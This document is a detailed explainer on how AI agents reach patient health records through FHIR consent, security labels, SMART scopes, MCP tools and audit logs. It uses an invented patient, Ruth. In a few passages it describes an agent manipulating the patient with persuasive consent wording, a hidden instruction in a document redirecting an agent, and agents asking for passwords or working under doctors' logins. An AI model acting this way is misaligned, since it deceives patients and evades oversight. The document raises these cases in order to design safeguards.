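The difficult part of recording consent is translating the patient's words into rules that software can apply. If Ruth writes "don't send my rehab records to the insurance people", an employee has to decide whether "rehab records" includes the visit note in which her diabetes doctor mentions the addiction, and whether "the insurance people" includes the vendor whose agent files her forms. If the employee guesses wrong, the resource will still look correct. A hospital could catch many such errors by showing Ruth the effect before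 she signs, for example by listing the documents her insurer would no longer receive.

After that, the hospital has to store the consent where its software will find it. There is no national register of consents, so the addiction clinic, the hospital and the insurer may each hold a different one. A consent can refer to an earlier one, forming a chain back to the original. HL7 warns that an application shouldn't assume it is authorised to follow that chain. A second hospital might therefore have to act on a copy of Ruth's consent without being able to see what she signed.

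When a request arrives, the software looks for a consent that matches the patient, date, recipient and purpose. The recipient can be hard to match. If the specialist's clinic hires a vendor to run its agent, the request may come from the vendor, which Ruth's consent doesn't name. The software can then match the request to her consent only if someone has recorded that the vendor works for the clinic.

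### Labels, and the decision to release

The example consent refers to records "labelled as substance use", so it has no effect until those labels exist. HL7's Data Segmentation for Privacy (DS4P) standard defines them. A label can specify how confidential the information is (for example, "restricted"), why it is sensitive, and how the recipient must handle it, such as not passing it on without consent. The standard was written for care summaries sent as single documents, and it allows labels on the whole document, one section, or one entry such as a diagnosis. In FHIR, each resource can carry its own labels.

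A program called a decision service then combines the consent, the labels and the stated purpose. For each item in the requested data, it first checks the label. If the consent has an exception for that label, the service checks whether the recipient and purpose fall within it. It then allows the item, denies it, or removes part of it. Ruth's consent would produce these results:

| Who is asking, and why | Item | Result |
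| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital's agent, for payment | HbA1c result with no sensitive label | Allow |
| Hospital's agent, for payment | Addiction summary | Deny |
| Specialist's clinic, for treatment | Addiction summary | Allow, with the label still attached |
| Specialist's clinic, for research | Addiction summary | Deny |
| Hospital's agent, for payment | Visit note with one labelled paragraph | Redact the paragraph |

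The third and fourth rows differ only in the purpose, which the requester supplies. The service can compare the stated purpose with the consent, but it can't verify that the statement is true.

Redaction is the hardest result to produce. A clinic letter often reaches the FHIR server as one block of text with one label, so the service can only release or withhold the whole letter. The hospital could have another language model find the sensitive paragraph, but then Ruth's protection depends on that model's accuracy. The service also has to decide whether to tell the reader that something was removed. A notice reading "substance use information removed" reveals most of what Ruth wanted to hide, but without a notice a doctor could treat an incomplete letter as complete. The least bad option seems to be a general notice on every record, complete or not, that some information may be missing.

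Poor labelling can also hold back information that patients want to share. The federal information-blocking rules generally bar conduct likely to interfere with access to electronic records, but they make an allowance for a record holder that cannot clearly separate what it may withhold from what it could share. The *HTI-3 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from ONC, the HHS office for health information technology, calls this allowance the segmentation condition. A hospital that can't split a letter may therefore be able to withhold all of it, including the part about Ruth's insulin.

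### When the medication list gives the diagnosis away

Suppose the hospital labels Ruth's addiction summary correctly but leaves her old buprenorphine prescriptions unlabelled. An agent can then infer the addiction from the prescriptions and reveal it to the insurer, even though the decision service works as designed.

A hospital can label prescriptions too, using a table that links drug codes to sensitivities, but the table will hide too much and still miss other clues. The label would be wrong for patients who take buprenorphine for pain. Hiding a current prescription could also put the patient at risk, because the drug interacts dangerously with sedatives and can interfere with other opioids. A urine drug screen, a prescription for an overdose antidote or a run of weekly visits could suggest the same diagnosis. A table that covered every clue would hide much of the chart, and language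 models are good at combining weak clues that its designers would miss.

Coded queries protect Ruth better than labels do for the glucose-monitor form, because they never fetch the buprenorphine prescriptions. They can't help with tasks that need the full medication list, such as checking a new drug for interactions. For those tasks, the hospital would have to accept that the reader may work out the diagnosis, and tell Ruth this when she asks the hospital to keep the summary private.

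### How much of this US systems use

ONC certifies record systems, and hospitals need certified systems to take part in some Medicare payment programmes. Two of ONC's certification criteria have covered "security tags", meaning DS4P labels, one for sending tagged care summaries and the other for receiving them. Both are optional, so a vendor can sell a certified system that meets neither.

The test for receiving tags is also undemanding. According to ONC's *§170.315(b)(8) Security tags*, a tester inspects sample summaries to confirm that the system can receive tags at the document, section and entry levels. The vendor then attests that its system preserves the tags. The vendor must also identify its policies for handling tagged documents, but the test doesn't check whether the system withholds tagged items from anyone, so a system that passes could still let an agent read everything.

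There seems to be no good public figure for how many hospitals apply these tags. In a 2021 survey that ONC (2025) cited, 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians reported having a certified record system, but this is almost no evidence of how many use the tags.

The same document, ONC's December 2025 proposal for the HTI-5 rule, listed both security-tag criteria among the 34 it proposed to remove. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule of October 2026 removed only 14 and revised seven. ONC therefore kept 20 criteria it had planned to remove. It left another 39 unchanged, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), while the proposal would have left only 19 unchanged, by the count in Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*.

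The totals suggest that the security tags were not among the 20 surviving criteria, but this is uncertain. Pennic reports that ONC preserved "foundational privacy and security requirements" and kept its baselines for usability and quality management. If that means all 13 criteria under the privacy heading and the three on usability and quality, they make up 16 of the 20, and only four of the other 18 candidates survived. The security tags are among those 18 because the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), deals with them under care coordination. The rule also describes the criteria it targets as "functionality-oriented and non-FHIR-based certification criteria", which fits tags on older-style documents. A vendor should still check the final text of section 170.315(b)(7) and (8) before dropping the feature.

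Removing the criteria would change little in practice, since vendors were free to skip them and hospitals may label records regardless. ONC argues that removing older criteria makes room for new requirements based on FHIR, and it expects AI systems to use FHIR interfaces. But if it drops the tests for tagged documents before it requires labels in FHIR, the federal programme will have no test of labelling while agents are being connected.

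The Consent resource isn't in much wider use. HL7 rates it at maturity level 2, on a scale that runs to 5, in release 4 of FHIR, the version that certified US interfaces use. HL7 classes it there as "trial use", so its design can still change. (A draft of release 6 marks it as stable.)

US projects have also simplified it heavily. HL7's Da Vinci project writes specifications for exchanges involving health insurers. The consent format in its *Da Vinci Health Record Exchange (HRex)* prohibits limiting a disclosure by security label or purpose, and leaves such rules to a general policy that the consent refers to. A related HL7 format for data exchange by insurers accepts only "permit", with a start and end date and at least two named parties. Neither format could record Ruth's consent. This is defensible, because an insurer can apply a simple permission reliably even if it has no labels, whereas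 a detailed consent that nobody can apply would falsely reassure Ruth. But she must then accept the policy on offer or refuse the exchange. An international guide, IHE's *Privacy Consent on FHIR (PCF)* (2025), includes a profile for more detailed consents.

### Two consents that conflict

Suppose that in March Ruth signs the single Part 2 consent, which allows disclosures for payment. In June she uses the hospital's portal to refuse any disclosure of her addiction summary to her insurer. Both the consent and the refusal are in force when the hospital's agent requests the summary in July.

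FHIR supplies the format for the two consents, but the hospital has to choose the rule for which one takes precedence. If the latest consent does, the summary stays private, which seems to be what Ruth wants. But that rule would also let a form she signed in a hurry at the admissions desk in August cancel her careful choice in June. If the most restrictive consent takes precedence, the August form can't override the June choice, but Ruth can't loosen her restriction later unless someone finds the old consent and ends it.

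The original Privacy Rule of December 2000 addressed a similar problem by requiring a covered entity with conflicting permissions to follow the more restrictive one. The entity could try to resolve the conflict by asking the patient and documenting her answer. HHS dropped that provision in 2002, but it is still a sensible design for software. The decision service would withhold the summary until an employee had asked Ruth which choice she meant, and the hospital would then mark the other consent as inactive. For payment work, a delay of a few days does little harm. Part 2 has its own exception for emergencies, which the service should apply without waiting for an answer.

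The agent shouldn't settle the question by reading both forms and judging what Ruth probably meant. It might judge well, but its operator would have trouble showing later why the summary went out.

### Revocation after the agent has read the record

In the next case, Ruth consents to the hospital's agent using her addiction summary, and the agent saves a note in its memory: "Opioid addiction, treated 2017. Avoid opioid painkillers." A month later, she revokes her consent.

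ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule Overview and Key Dates* (2024) describes a requirement that certified systems be able to end an app's access within one hour of a patient's request. A hospital can apply a similar deadline to its own agents by changing the Consent resource and having the decision service check it on every request. But an agent can still use a note already in its memory, because the decision service checks consent only when the agent sends the server a request.

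Writing the note was lawful because Ruth had not yet revoked her consent. Using it for a new form after she revoked consent is harder to defend, because that is a new use of the information. The hospital's lawyers might argue that the note is part of its records, since neither HIPAA nor Part 2 mentions an agent's memory, but an operator would be unwise to rely on that argument.

To carry out a revocation properly, the operator needs to know where each remembered fact came from. Each memory entry would need to list the identifiers of its source resources and the strictest label on any of them. When Ruth revokes her consent, the operator's software can then delete every entry that depends on the addiction summary and have the agent rebuild its own summary from the records still available. The software would have to do the same for saved conversations and search indexes. Backups usually take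 longer to clear. If the operator has trained a model on the notes, deleting them won't reliably remove the information from the model, so it is much better not to train on them in the first place.

Good record-keeping doesn't resolve every case. The warning "Avoid opioid painkillers" came from the addiction summary, but it could also prevent serious harm. A doctor who relied on it may already have put it in the chart, where the hospital generally has to keep it as part of the medical record. The agent should delete its own copy, and a clinician should talk to Ruth about whether the warning can stay in some form she accepts.

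The simplest solution is for the agent to keep no memory of labelled records. Rereading them takes little work, since the coded queries for Ruth's form return only seven items, and each new reading is subject to the current consent. The rule would be more limiting for an agent that follows a patient for years, because its usefulness depends partly on memory. Ruth's own assistant is such an agent, and disconnecting it from the hospital doesn't erase the information it has stored.

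### Is one consent enough for many later steps?

An agent decides what to read after the patient has agreed, but her consent can still be informed. A patient who consents to an operation doesn't approve each incision. She knows the aim and the main risks, and she relies on the surgeon to stay within them. Ruth could give informed consent to her assistant's task without predicting its queries if she knew which kinds of record it could reach, who could receive them, for what purpose, and until when.

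The comparison with a surgeon holds only if the assistant's limits are real. A surgeon has professional duties and can lose a licence, but the assistant is limited only by what its operator and the hospital's server impose. If Ruth thinks the assistant will write a one-page history, and it also sends her chart to another company's agent for analysis, she didn't give informed consent to that step, even if a broad phrase on the approval page covered it. She might also share her medication list without realising that it reveals her addiction, and a list of data types wouldn't have made that clear.

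Standards for recording such limits are at an early stage. *John Moehrke Consent About AI* (Moehrke, 2026) is a draft guide to FHIR consents about AI that includes a profile called ConsentWithLimits. The guide is at version 0.1.0, is the work of one specialist, and is not an approved standard.

The main alternative to a standing consent is to ask Ruth before each step. She would then know exactly what the agent was about to read and could refuse one item without cancelling the task. But people stop paying attention to frequent requests. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation, and that only 3% of online survey respondents could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. Trained professionals also stop paying attention when warnings are frequent. *Overriding of Drug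 Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts.

Neither study tested patients supervising AI agents, and both are old. Some of the overridden alerts were irrelevant, so ignoring them was reasonable. Still, Ruth probably wouldn't read the fortieth request about her own chart more carefully than a doctor reads a drug warning. Her assistant is going through about 1,800 resources. If it asked about each one, she would either give up or approve everything, which would leave the operator with 1,800 recorded approvals that are poor evidence of what she wanted. Step-by-step approval also halts the work whenever she is asleep or busy.

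A better arrangement is a standing consent with narrow limits and an expiry date, plus a question whenever the agent is about to go beyond those limits. Ruth could let the assistant use her ordinary records for 30 days to write her history. It would ask again before opening anything labelled as substance use or mental health, sending data to a new company, or using the record for another purpose. That might mean two or three questions for the whole task, few enough that she would probably read them. This approach depends on good labels, which many hospitals don't have, so for now the assistant would sometimes fail to ask when it should.

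The operator should also fix the wording of those questions in advance. Otherwise, an agent trained to finish its task could write "I need your full history to keep you safe" when it is asking to open the addiction summary, and Ruth would base her decision on persuasive wording instead of an accurate description of the request.

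## SMART on FHIR scopes: what they allow and what they cannot express

Few US hospitals can apply a detailed consent automatically, so the scopes in an agent's access grant are the main limit on what it reads. Scopes can restrict Ruth's assistant to her own record, and the hospital's agent to diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results. They can't restrict either agent to one purpose, or control what it does with a record after the server releases it.

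### How an agent gets a token

HL7's *SMART App Launch* sets out the exchange between a piece of software and a hospital's servers. The assistant's maker first registers the assistant with the hospital. It lists the web addresses to which the hospital may send users back, and it receives an identifier. When Ruth connects her record, the exchange has seven steps:

1. The assistant fetches a discovery document, a small file at a fixed location on the hospital's FHIR server. The file lists the addresses for login and tokens, and the features the server supports.
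2. The assistant sends Ruth's browser to the login address with its identifier, the scopes it wants and the address of the FHIR server it wants to use.
3. Ruth signs in and approves the request.
4. The hospital's authorisation server sends her browser back to the assistant with a code, which usually expires within about a minute.
5. The assistant trades the code for an access token. It must also prove that it started the exchange, so that a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
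6. The assistant attaches the token to each request for records. The FHIR server checks that the token is meant for that server, is still valid and has a scope that covers the request.
7. When the access token expires, the assistant can use a second token, called a refresh token, to get a new one. The new token can have the same scopes or fewer, but never more.

HL7 recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour, far less than the year in Google Cloud's sample. A refresh token can last much longer, because the hospital's server chooses its lifetime. The assistant has to request a scope called `offline_access` if it is going to check for new results before each appointment while Ruth is away. A similar scope, `online_access`, works only while the user is online.

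The reply in step 5 lists the scopes the server granted, which may differ from those the assistant requested. The assistant's software should read that list. Otherwise, if it requested access to everything but was granted access only to laboratory results, it might write that Ruth takes no medicines.

### Connecting with and without a user

Ruth opens the assistant and signs in to the hospital from there, which HL7 calls a standalone launch. The hospital's agent can use an electronic health record (EHR) launch, in which an employee who has Ruth's chart open starts the agent from inside the record system. The system passes the agent a code for the current session, and the agent includes that code in its request so the server can identify the employee and the patient.

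SMART doesn't keep the two screens synchronised afterwards. If the employee opens another patient's chart while the agent is working, the agent continues to use Ruth's. An agent that runs for several minutes should therefore display the patient's name next to its draft, or the employee could approve a form for the wrong person.

HL7's *Backend Services* covers software that runs with no user present. The hospital decides in advance which data the software may read and registers a public key for it. To get an access token, the software signs a one-time message with the matching private key. The token should last no more than five minutes. The server shouldn't issue a refresh token, but the software can request another access token whenever it needs one. SMART Health IT, the project behind the standard, told federal officials that organisations need this kind of access for AI processing "without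 a user in the loop".

This route would suit an agent that files forms overnight, but its scopes aren't normally tied to one patient. If the hospital pre-approves access to laboratory results for all its patients, the agent could read anyone's results while working on Ruth's form. HL7 allows single-patient scopes here only if the two sides agree separately on how to identify the patient. For prior authorisation, having an employee start the agent from the patient's chart is safer, and the example below assumes that Ruth's hospital does this.

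### How to read a scope

A scope for clinical data looks like this:

`patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory`

It lets software read and search one patient's laboratory results. (A full filter usually also identifies the coding system that defines "laboratory".) Each part has a few possible values:

| Part | Value | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix | `patient/` | Records about one patient |
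| | `user/` | Any record that the signed-in user can open |
| | `system/` | Any record that the hospital has pre-approved for this software |
| Type | `Observation` | One type of resource |
| | `*` | Every type |
| Actions | `c`, `r`, `u`, `d`, `s` | Create, read, update, delete and search, always in that order |
| Filter | `?category=laboratory` | Only records that match |

An agent exploring a chart needs both "read", which means fetching an item whose identifier the software already has, and "search", which means looking for items that match a query.

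Version 1 of SMART had only `read`, `write` and `*`, which stood for both. In version 2 terms, `read` equals `rs` and `write` equals `cud`, so a version 1 scope couldn't let an agent add documents without also letting it delete them. Version 1 had no filters either. HL7's *SMART Application Launch Framework Implementation Guide Release 1.0.0* defended broad access on the grounds that programs that pass data between hospital systems commonly had it too. That comparison is a poor one for an agent that chooses its own queries, though it was reasonable for software whose programmers had fixed every query.

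Scopes can only add access. If a grant contains both `patient/Observation.rs` and the laboratory-only scope above, the software can read every observation, because the first scope already allows it. Scopes also cannot dependably express "everything except". FHIR searches can exclude records with a particular label, and a server might accept such an exclusion as a filter, but it would work only if the hospital had labelled the records.

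### The scopes for Ruth's two agents

Ruth wants her assistant to read the whole record and to check it again before later visits. Its request would contain these scopes:

`launch/patient offline_access patient/*.rs`

The first asks the server to identify the patient. None of them lets the assistant change anything in the hospital's record.

The hospital's agent currently has `launch patient/*.rs`, which covers the whole chart. (`launch` refers to the session that the employee started.) For the glucose-monitor form, the hospital could replace it with four narrower scopes:

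`launch patient/Condition.rs patient/MedicationRequest.rs patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory`

Under this grant, the server would allow a search for Ruth's two latest HbA1c results:

`GET /Observation?patient=patient123&category=laboratory&code=4548-4&_sort=-date&_count=2`

It would reject a request for her documents, which include the addiction summary:

`GET /DocumentReference?patient=patient123`

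The rejection normally comes as error 403, "forbidden". Under the hospital's current grant, the server would answer both requests.

The result of a request for all of Ruth's observations is less predictable, because a server could reject it or return only the laboratory results. An agent that gets the shorter list without an explanation may conclude that nobody has measured her blood pressure. The operator should test what each hospital's server does, and have the agent report "not permitted" separately from "not found".

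Ruth's invented chart illustrates how much data each grant would leave accessible. Suppose 890 of her 1,240 observations are laboratory results, and 36 of those are HbA1c results.

| Grant | Resources the agent could read |
| --- | --- |
| Every type | 1,800 |
| Diagnoses, prescriptions and all observations | 1,350 |
| Diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results | 1,000 |
| Diagnoses, prescriptions and HbA1c results | 146 |
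| What the form needs | 4 |

The third grant excludes the addiction summary, but the agent could still read 250 times as many items as the form needs. Those items include her old buprenorphine prescriptions and any urine drug screen, because a drug screen is a laboratory result. The fourth grant is much better, but it depends on a filter that many servers may not support.

### What certified systems must support

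The rules for certified record systems have moved from version 1 of SMART to version 2. ONC's *§170.315(g)(10) Standardized API for patient and population services* says SMART 1.0.0 expired as an accepted standard on 1 January 2026, leaving version 2.0.0. ONC relaxed enforcement of that deadline in November 2025 because government funding had lapsed.

The HTI-5 rule of October 2026 doesn't appear to have changed the required version. According to Drummond Group, the proposal kept the criterion for FHIR interfaces, and the final rule has no section amending that criterion. The final rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027. The required version is slightly behind HL7's current one, 2.2.0.

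Certification requires systems to support filters by category for observations and diagnoses, but no other filters. The hospital can therefore rely on the laboratory-only scope, but it would have to ask its vendor whether the system can filter for HbA1c alone. The criterion covers only reading and searching, so an agent that saves forms or corrects entries depends on functions the vendor has chosen to offer. This may change, since ONC wants future requirements to "move beyond read-only interactions". The choice between `c`, `u` and `d` would then matter much more.

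A server can support version 2 without requiring apps to use it. Oracle Health's *Authorization Framework* lists both versions, and *SMART on FHIR*, a developer guide from the health-data platform Opala, still uses version 1 scopes. An agent built from such a guide would request `patient/Observation.read` and could read every observation, even if it needed only two.

### What the approval screen shows

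HL7 doesn't prescribe the wording of the page where Ruth approves her assistant. Most servers show the app's name and translate each scope into a phrase, which can be broader or narrower than a patient expects. Wasatch's *Scopes Reference*, a US care provider's list for developers, describes `patient/Observation.rs` as covering laboratory results, vital signs and social history. A patient who sees only "test results" might not realise she is also sharing her answers about smoking or housing.

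Certified systems must let a patient approve individual types of resource, even when an app requests access to everything. Ruth could therefore refuse to share documents, which would keep the addiction summary at the hospital. But she can't refuse a single document, so she would also withhold the clinic letters that her new specialist may need. Choosing by resource type is still better than having to share the whole record or nothing.

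The authorisation screen doesn't list the searches the agent will run or the other companies it will send data to, because the server doesn't have that information. The agent's maker can supply a description of the agent, but the server can't verify it.

Hospital employees might not see an approval screen. HL7 leaves the decision to the hospital's own rules and makes asking the user optional, so a server can approve an agent's scopes automatically. SMART Health IT reports that clinicians expect a "zero-click" launch, which is hard to object to because people soon stop reading screens that appear many times a day. With automatic approval, the hospital effectively decides when an administrator registers the agent. If the administrator accepts `patient/*.rs`, the agent can read the whole chart of any patient from whose chart an employee starts it. The privacy officer should review the scopes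 at registration, since that may be the last time anyone looks at them.

### How scopes and the user's rights combine

A scope doesn't give software more access than its user has. Greenway Health's *Authorization Scopes*, a record vendor's guide, gives the example of a patient who approves an app that asks for Patient resources. The app can't use that scope to list everyone in the practice, because the patient isn't allowed to see them. The hospital may have further rules of its own, such as holding back some results until a doctor has reviewed them. Where a user is signed in, the server releases only what all three allow:

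released records = granted scopes ∩ user's rights ∩ hospital's rules

The symbol ∩ means the records the sets have in common. Backend Services has no user, so the records the hospital has pre-approved take the place of the user's rights.

SMART covers only how users pass their permissions on to an app. Mandel (2020) explained in *Authorization for transactions*, an online discussion among developers, that the record system decides what a user may see, and that state laws and health-system policies make the details very complicated.

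That division of work causes trouble when the user is a doctor. Many hospitals let doctors open far more charts than they need, because a doctor may have to treat a stranger in an emergency. They rely on training, professional duties and the threat of discipline to stop doctors from browsing. An agent with `user/*.rs` gets the same access without those restraints. The `patient/` prefix avoids most of this problem by tying the agent to one chart, so a hospital should allow `user/` scopes only for tasks that involve many patients, such as managing a clinic's appointments.

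### What a scope can't express

A filter tests each record separately. It can check whether a record is a laboratory result, but it can't select "the two latest HbA1c results", because that requires comparing results with one another. The agent can request only two, as in the example above, but the grant can't prevent it from requesting more. A date filter would work in principle, because each record has its own date, but certified systems don't have to support one.

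Scopes also don't limit the number of requests. The hospital's agent could make three searches or 3,000 with the same token. A server may limit requests per minute to prevent overload, but that is a separate setting, and it slows an agent down without limiting the total.

A scope also cannot set the order of events. The hospital might want the agent to check the insurer's list, fetch the listed items, and open a clinic note only after an employee agrees. SMART has no scope that makes access to clinic notes conditional on approval. An operator can imitate the rule by leaving documents out of the first grant and requesting access to them in a second grant after the employee agrees.

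The hospital may also want the agent to draft the form but leave an employee to send it. The five letters cover actions on a FHIR server, such as creating and changing records, and none of them means "submit to the insurer". The form goes through another system, so the scopes for Ruth's chart don't affect whether the agent can send it. The hospital can enforce the rule by giving the login for the insurer's system to the employee and not the agent.

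The most important thing scopes cannot express is the purpose of a request. Suppose the hospital's agent searches for Ruth's HbA1c results on Monday to complete the form. On Tuesday it makes the same search to pick patients for a manufacturer's paid advertising campaign. The requests and the scopes are identical, so the server answers both. The first search is ordinary payment work, but the second would generally need Ruth's signed authorisation.

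The server cannot control onward sharing either. If the agent properly reads a prescription and then emails it to the wrong company, the mistake happens after the FHIR server has returned the data.

An agent can therefore break HIPAA while staying within its scopes. The hospital's current grant lets the agent read all 1,800 resources for a form that needs four, which violates the minimum necessary standard even though the server enforces every scope correctly. In the formula above, only the hospital's own rules offer protection, and they could withhold the addiction summary from payment work if someone has programmed them to. HL7 places user authentication, session time-outs, security auditing and the accounting of disclosures outside SMART, so a hospital can follow SMART exactly and still fail its security duties.

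The server can also refuse a request that HIPAA allows. For example, Ruth's specialist may need her clinic letters to treat her, but the server will refuse his request if his software has only the laboratory scope. A refusal for lack of a scope is therefore not evidence that the request was illegal.

### Richer requests

The most direct repair is to let software describe its task in more detail. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth published in 2023, lets software send structured data alongside its scopes or in place of them. For Ruth's form, the data might look like this, with invented field names:

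```
type:          prior-authorisation-evidence
patient:       patient123
purpose:       payment
records:       HbA1c results, latest 2
               current insulin prescription
               diabetes diagnosis
max_requests:  10
recipient:     Ruth's insurer
may_send:      no
```

A FHIR server handles every search, so it could enforce limits on which patient and records the agent can access and how many requests it can make. That would solve the problem of how much data the agent can retrieve. The server couldn't enforce the purpose, the recipient or the ban on sending, because those depend on what the agent does elsewhere. Recording them would still have some value, because if the form went to the wrong company, the hospital could show what the operator had declared beforehand.

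SMART 2.2.0 uses the format much more narrowly, in an experimental feature for issuing one token that works on several FHIR servers. The structured data lists the servers, their FHIR versions, the scopes and the patient's identifier on each. It has no field for purpose or quantity.

The difficulty is getting vendors to agree on what the fields mean. If one server interprets "latest 2" as two results and another as two days of results, an agent will get different data from each. The OAuth extension requires a server to refuse a type of request that it doesn't recognise. This is safer than ignoring the limits, but few hospitals would be able to answer early users' requests. The change looks useful over several years, but hospitals can't rely on it today.

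### Tokens for a single task

Another proposal is to issue a token that covers one task and then expires. This helps if someone steals the token or if an agent tries to use it for a different job the next day, but a short lifetime does little to limit how much an agent reads. If the server returns 100 resources per page and each page takes a second, the agent can copy Ruth's entire chart in 18 seconds, and 16 charts of that size in five minutes.

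The token therefore needs narrow scopes as well as a short lifetime, and SMART allows this. When software uses a refresh token, it can ask for fewer scopes than the original grant. In Backend Services, HL7 recommends limiting each token to the resources requested. An operator could have a small conventional program hold the refresh token or signing key and give the agent only a token for the current task. If a document contained a hidden instruction to fetch Ruth's letters, the agent might try to follow it, but the server would refuse the request.

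This works only if the agent can't access the refresh token or the key. With either one, it could request a token with broader scopes. Someone also has to decide which scopes each task needs. For common forms, the hospital can use the written protocol it uses for the minimum necessary standard.

The Argonaut Project, which develops FHIR specifications, has drafted a way for software to get access to a patient's data without asking the patient to log in again (*SMART Permission Tickets*, 2026). A trusted issuer checks who the patient is, who is asking and why, then signs a digital ticket. The software presents the ticket to a hospital, which can exchange it for a token. The token covers only what the ticket, the software's request and the hospital's own rules all allow.

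The ticket can limit access to a range of dates, which certified servers aren't required to support in scopes. *SMART Permission Tickets* gives an example of a ticket that lasts one hour and covers four types of record over five years. Ruth finished her addiction treatment nine years ago, so a five-year window could exclude the clinic's records from that time, but it wouldn't exclude a recent visit note that mentions the treatment.

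Tickets also handle purpose better than scopes do, because each type of ticket is for a particular use, such as a patient's own access or an insurer's review of a claim. The issuer vouches for the purpose, so the hospital doesn't have to rely only on the operator's claim. But the issuer can only check the purpose when it signs the ticket. The Argonaut Project leaves later use, storage and onward sharing to contracts and the law, and it describes scopes as "technical access boundaries" that don't include all of a recipient's duties. The August 2026 version is a draft, and most of its value depends on hospitals agreeing on which issuers to trust.

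### Putting the Model Context Protocol in front of FHIR

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect language models to tools. An MCP server gives the agent a list of named tools, and when the agent calls one with a few inputs, the server runs the code. In HTI-5, ONC named MCP as a newer standard that could be combined with FHIR. In that setup, the MCP server can hold the FHIR token so that the agent never sees it.

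Whether this protects Ruth depends on which tools the server offers. If one tool runs any FHIR search the agent writes, the agent can read as much as before. The hospital could instead offer `get_monitor_evidence`, a tool that runs the coded queries for this form. It would return the four items the form needs, plus three similar diagnoses and prescriptions that match the same codes. A second tool, `save_draft`, could save the completed form for an employee to check. Without a sending tool, the agent can't send the form through this server.

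Ordinary code behind these tools can enforce several limits that scopes can't express. It can return only the latest two results, block a second search and require the employee's approval before it opens a clinic note. MCP doesn't supply those limits, so a programmer has to write them, and could write the same ones behind any other interface. MCP's advantage is that many agents can already use it, so the hospital could change agents without rebuilding its tools.

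The arrangement can also weaken security. If an MCP server uses one broad FHIR token for every employee, the FHIR server cannot apply each employee's own access rights. The MCP server then has to check each call, and the FHIR server won't block calls that the MCP server wrongly allows. The tool for Ruth's form should take her identifier from the session the employee started, not from the agent. Otherwise, an agent that mixes up two patients could fetch the wrong chart with a valid token.

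Agents also often connect to more than one MCP server. The hospital might omit a sending tool from its server, while the vendor connects the same agent to an email tool for other work. The agent could then pass Ruth's results from the hospital's server to the email tool, even though each server followed its own rules. Only someone who controls all the agent's tools can prevent that, and for the hospital's agent this is usually the vendor.

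For prior authorisation, narrow tools and a separate token for each task seem the best choice now, because the hospital can list in advance what each common form needs. Ruth's assistant is harder to restrict this way because she wants it to look for connections that neither she nor the hospital has thought of. A fixed list of queries would remove much of its usefulness. Scopes can still limit which types of record it reads and how long its access lasts.

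## Agent identity, delegation and audit logs

Scopes limit what an agent can read, but they don't record who read it. Suppose the hospital's agent opens Ruth's addiction summary on 2 December 2026. A year later Ruth finds out that her insurer knows about the addiction, and she asks the hospital who opened the document. The hospital can answer only if its log records the agent separately from the employee who started it. HIPAA's Security Rule requires a log of some kind, but if the agent was working under a doctor's login, the log will show the name of a doctor who may never have seen the summary.

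### What the Security Rule requires

The main duties are in section 164.312, which eCFR's *Technical safeguards* reproduces. Four of them bear directly on agents:

- **Access control.** Systems that hold electronic PHI must admit only "persons or software programs that have been granted access rights".
- **Unique user identification.** The organisation must assign each user a unique name or number, so that it can track what that user does.
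- **Audit controls.** It must record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic PHI.
- **Authentication.** It must verify that a person or entity seeking access "is the one claimed".

The HIPAA Security Rule allows access rights to be granted to "software programs" as well as people, so a hospital can already give an agent its own access rights. Another safeguard, automatic logoff, suits agents poorly because it ends a session only after a period of inactivity. It works for a nurse who walks away from a screen, but an agent that files forms all night is never inactive and so stays logged in.

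HHS's original proposal called for "context-based, role-based, and/or user-based access", according to its 2003 commentary in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations*. The final access control standard left that out. Context-based access would have been useful for agents because it can depend on the task in hand.

If a doctor gives an agent her password, the hospital probably fails two of the four duties, because nobody has granted the agent access rights and the entity seeking access isn't the one claimed. The hospital could argue that software always acts under somebody's login, and that nobody gives a web browser its own user name. The rule doesn't explicitly distinguish an agent from a browser, but the argument looks weak for an agent that works unattended, because it may open a discharge letter the doctor didn't know existed, while a browser fetches the page she clicked on.

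### What goes wrong under a doctor's login

Suppose Ruth's doctor lets the prior-authorisation agent work in her account. The hospital's log might look like this:

| Time | User | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:14:02 | Ruth's doctor | Searched Ruth's HbA1c results |
| 10:14:03 | Ruth's doctor | Opened Ruth's addiction summary |
| 10:15:30 | Ruth's doctor | Prescribed an antibiotic for another patient |

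The agent did the first two things and the doctor did the third, but the log doesn't record who did which. The hospital might discipline the doctor for opening the summary. Conversely, a doctor who had looked up a neighbour's chart could blame the agent, and the hospital would struggle to prove otherwise. Privacy officers also look for staff whose chart access is unusual. If an agent opens hundreds of charts a day in the doctor's name, a few that she opens improperly herself will be hard to spot.

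An agent that uses a doctor's account to fill in a form may need access for only a few minutes, but it keeps that access for as long as the account exists, which may be twenty years. If the agent misbehaves, the hospital can stop it by suspending the account, but this also locks the doctor out, perhaps while she is treating someone.

An agent can end up with a password without anyone planning it. The Model Context Protocol has an elicitation feature that lets software ask the user for more information during a task. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST staff members, warns that agents may use it to request login details. The protocol's specification advises against this, but a busy employee may well enter her password when prompted.

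### How common it is

The best-known figures come from a survey that Imprivata published in September 2026. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 250 US health-care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 72% said AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that this answer covered deployments that happened "at least occasionally". The 72% is therefore the share of organisations where someone at least sometimes skips the approval process, not the share of agents that are unapproved, and some of the tools may not be agents.

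Brinsa, a consultant, also reports how these organisations identify their agents in clinical work:

| How agents identify themselves | Share of organisations |
| --- | --- |
| Under delegated clinical identity | 35% |
| A mix of delegated identity and service accounts | 46% |
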